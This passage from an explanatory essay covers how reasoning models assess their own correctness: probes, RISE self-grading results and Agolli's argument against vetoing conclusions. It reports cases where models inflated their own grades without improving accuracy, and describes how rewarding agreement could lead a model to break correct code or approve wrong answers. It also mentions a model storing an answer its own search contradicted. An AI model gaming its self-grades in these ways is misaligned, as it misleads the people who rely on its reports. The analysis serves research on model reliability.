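Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop one model once it had probably found the right answer. At one setting, this cut token use by about 24%, while accuracy barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.2%. The model had therefore kept working after reaching answers that the probe could classify as correct. The researchers conclude that the model encodes whether its answers are correct but fails to use this information efficiently. One could reply that its training gave it little reason to stop, since training a model to imitate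 long solutions doesn't penalise unnecessary rechecking.

### Training a model to grade its own answers

If models make poor use of such information, developers can train them to judge their answers explicitly. Liu and colleagues do this with RISE. A verifier gives a solution 1 point for a correct answer in the required box, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the box and −1 for an answer outside it. The model then reads its own solution together with these rules, writes a critique and predicts the score. Training rewards the model when its prediction matches the verifier's score.

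The researchers compared this with the same training on answers alone, using models of three sizes and five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the averages, with sizes in billions of weights:

| Model size | Solved, answers only | Solved, RISE | Graded correctly, base model | Graded correctly, answers only | Graded correctly, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24.0% | 24.4% | 20.2% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
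| 3 | 32.5% | 33.5% | 25.3% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| 7 | 41.7% | 42.9% | 50.5% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

The models trained on answers alone graded their own work correctly only slightly more often than they solved the problems, which is roughly what we would expect if they approved almost everything they wrote. Training on final answers may have encouraged rechecking, but it didn't make these models good at grading their own work, and the largest became slightly worse at it than its base model.

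The improvement under RISE is partly due to how hard the problems were. The smallest RISE model solved 24.4% of them, so it could have graded up to 75.6% of its answers correctly by always predicting −0.5. But on the MATH problems it solved 54.6% and graded 75.9% of its answers correctly, which it couldn't have done by always giving the same verdict. It had learned something about which of its answers were right, though less than the average suggests.

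Although the models became much better at recognising errors, their answers also improved little, by at most 1.2 percentage points. The grades were more useful for choosing among several answers to the same problem. Weighting a vote among four answers by the model's own grades raised the largest model's accuracy by 1.9 points over an ordinary majority vote.

### When a model's answer and its self-assessment disagree

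The philosopher Eno Agolli, in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), distinguishes three ways in which a system can have information about its own errors:

- The system *contains* information if someone examining its internal states could in principle recover it.
- The system *uses* information if it affects which conclusions the system reaches and keeps.
- Information is *available to self-assessment* if it affects the system's judgements about whether its conclusions are justified.

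Zhang and colleagues' probe shows mainly that a model contains information about correctness. Switching off attention heads in the CountDown model shows that the model uses a comparison with the target. Neither result settles what information a model can use when someone asks whether its answer is justified. Agolli cites a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe detected a model's errors better than the model did when asked. The probe scored 0.85 and the model 0.74 on the measure Zhang and colleagues used.

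Because of such gaps, an agent could keep a conclusion that it judges unjustified, a state that philosophers call epistemic akrasia. Agolli imagines an agent that correctly infers that a program has a security hole. A reliable critic finds no specific mistake but warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but keeps its conclusion. It may seem obvious that the agent should drop the conclusion, and a developer could enforce this with a veto, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

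Agolli uses an invented example of a thousand such warnings to argue against the veto. In 900 cases the reasoning was unsound, and in 100 it was sound. The agent keeps a conclusion when an internal signal is present. Its self-assessment can't read that signal, but has a check of its own:

| Internal signal | Self-assessment's check | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
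| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 |

The agent keeps the conclusions in the top two rows. If each sound one earns a point and each unsound one loses a point, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. Its self-assessment approves a conclusion only when the check is favourable, and is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But the veto would change only the second row, where the self-assessment rejects conclusions the agent keeps. It is wrong about 57 of those 101 conclusions, and dropping them all would lower the score to 37. A self-assessment that is very reliable overall can therefore still be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent.

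Its objections are still useful in this example, because 44 of the 101 conclusions it disputes are unsound, compared with 1 in 39 of those it approves. Agolli concludes that an objection should lead to further checking. The objection should force the agent to withdraw a conclusion only if there is evidence that doing so makes the agent better at separating sound from unsound reasoning.

Instead of using a veto, developers could reward the agent whenever its answers and self-assessments agree. Agolli objects that such a reward doesn't specify whether the answer or the self-assessment should change. Suppose an agent writes a function that returns 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4, then judges that it should have averaged the two middle values. The agent could reach agreement by correcting the function or by learning to approve of 3. If the function were right and the criticism mistaken, it could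 reach agreement by breaking the function.

Agolli finds some evidence of both kinds of damage in earlier studies. Models asked to review their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When a model's own grades determined its reward, the grades went up but accuracy didn't. However, he acknowledges that no study has trained a model specifically to make its beliefs and self-assessments agree. Nor has anyone shown that a current model keeps sound conclusions because of a signal that its self-assessment can't use. His numbers show that enforcing agreement could do harm, but they don't show that it commonly does.

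RISE avoids part of this problem because it rewards the model for agreeing with an outside verifier. A model that approved every answer would lose reward whenever the verifier judged one incorrect. But this protection depends on how accurate the verifier is.

### Whose standard the check applies

Suppose the answer key used in training wrongly gave the higher middle value as the median of every even-length list. After training, we ask the model to check two functions without running them. One returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and the other returns 2.5.

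If the model's check copies the training verifier, the model should approve 3 and reject 2.5. If it learned its standard from human text, it should approve 2.5 and reject 3, and also repeat mistakes that are common in such text. The view that the standard is the model's own doesn't predict either verdict, because people's own standards are mostly inherited too. It predicts more about how the model treats the standard. On this view, we would expect the model to correct a function that fails its check, even where training had rewarded leaving it alone. We would also expect it to accept 3 only if the developer gives it a good reason, as with a faulty test.

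A model doesn't automatically learn its verifier's mistakes. If an answer key is wrong at random in one case out of ten, the model can't predict the errors, so judging correctly still earns the most reward. The model can learn a consistent mistake, but only if it occasionally produces the mistaken answer, because otherwise training has nothing to strengthen. One problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* had a wrong label, and the model almost never gave the labelled answer.

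Training a model to grade itself removes this obstacle. RISE has only three scores, so a model will sometimes predict whichever one a faulty verifier assigns. A model could therefore quickly learn to approve a strange wrong answer that it would be unlikely to produce, or to reject a correct one. If so, RISE should teach a model a verifier's consistent mistakes more readily than training on answers alone. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't test this inference.

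Evidence from base models suggests that models learn the habit of checking largely from text. But some of that text was written by other models. Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues studied had learned long reasoning from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, whose own training used a verifier. We also can't infer from the source of the habit which standard a model now applies, because the habit and the standard can come from different places.

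On ordinary mathematics problems, the answer key and the textbooks nearly always agree, so a model that checks its work well could be following either standard. Researchers could distinguish the two by training a probe on problems where they agree, then applying it to the even-length medians that the faulty key got wrong. The probe might classify the correct median, 2.5, as right while the model wrote that the key's answer, 3, was right. In Agolli's terms, the model would then contain the textbook standard but apply the verifier's when assessing its own work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar split in Ghosh's experiment, when it stored an answer that its own search had contradicted.

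Researchers could test whether the model can use the textbook standard by strengthening the internal signal that the probe found, much as Lee and colleagues pushed their model towards announcing success. If the model then changed 3 to 2.5 in its function, the standard could guide its work even though training had rewarded the opposite, which would count against calling the check a mere copy of the verifier. The evidence would be stronger if the model made the correction without any intervention, because the researchers would have supplied neither the standard nor the push to follow it.
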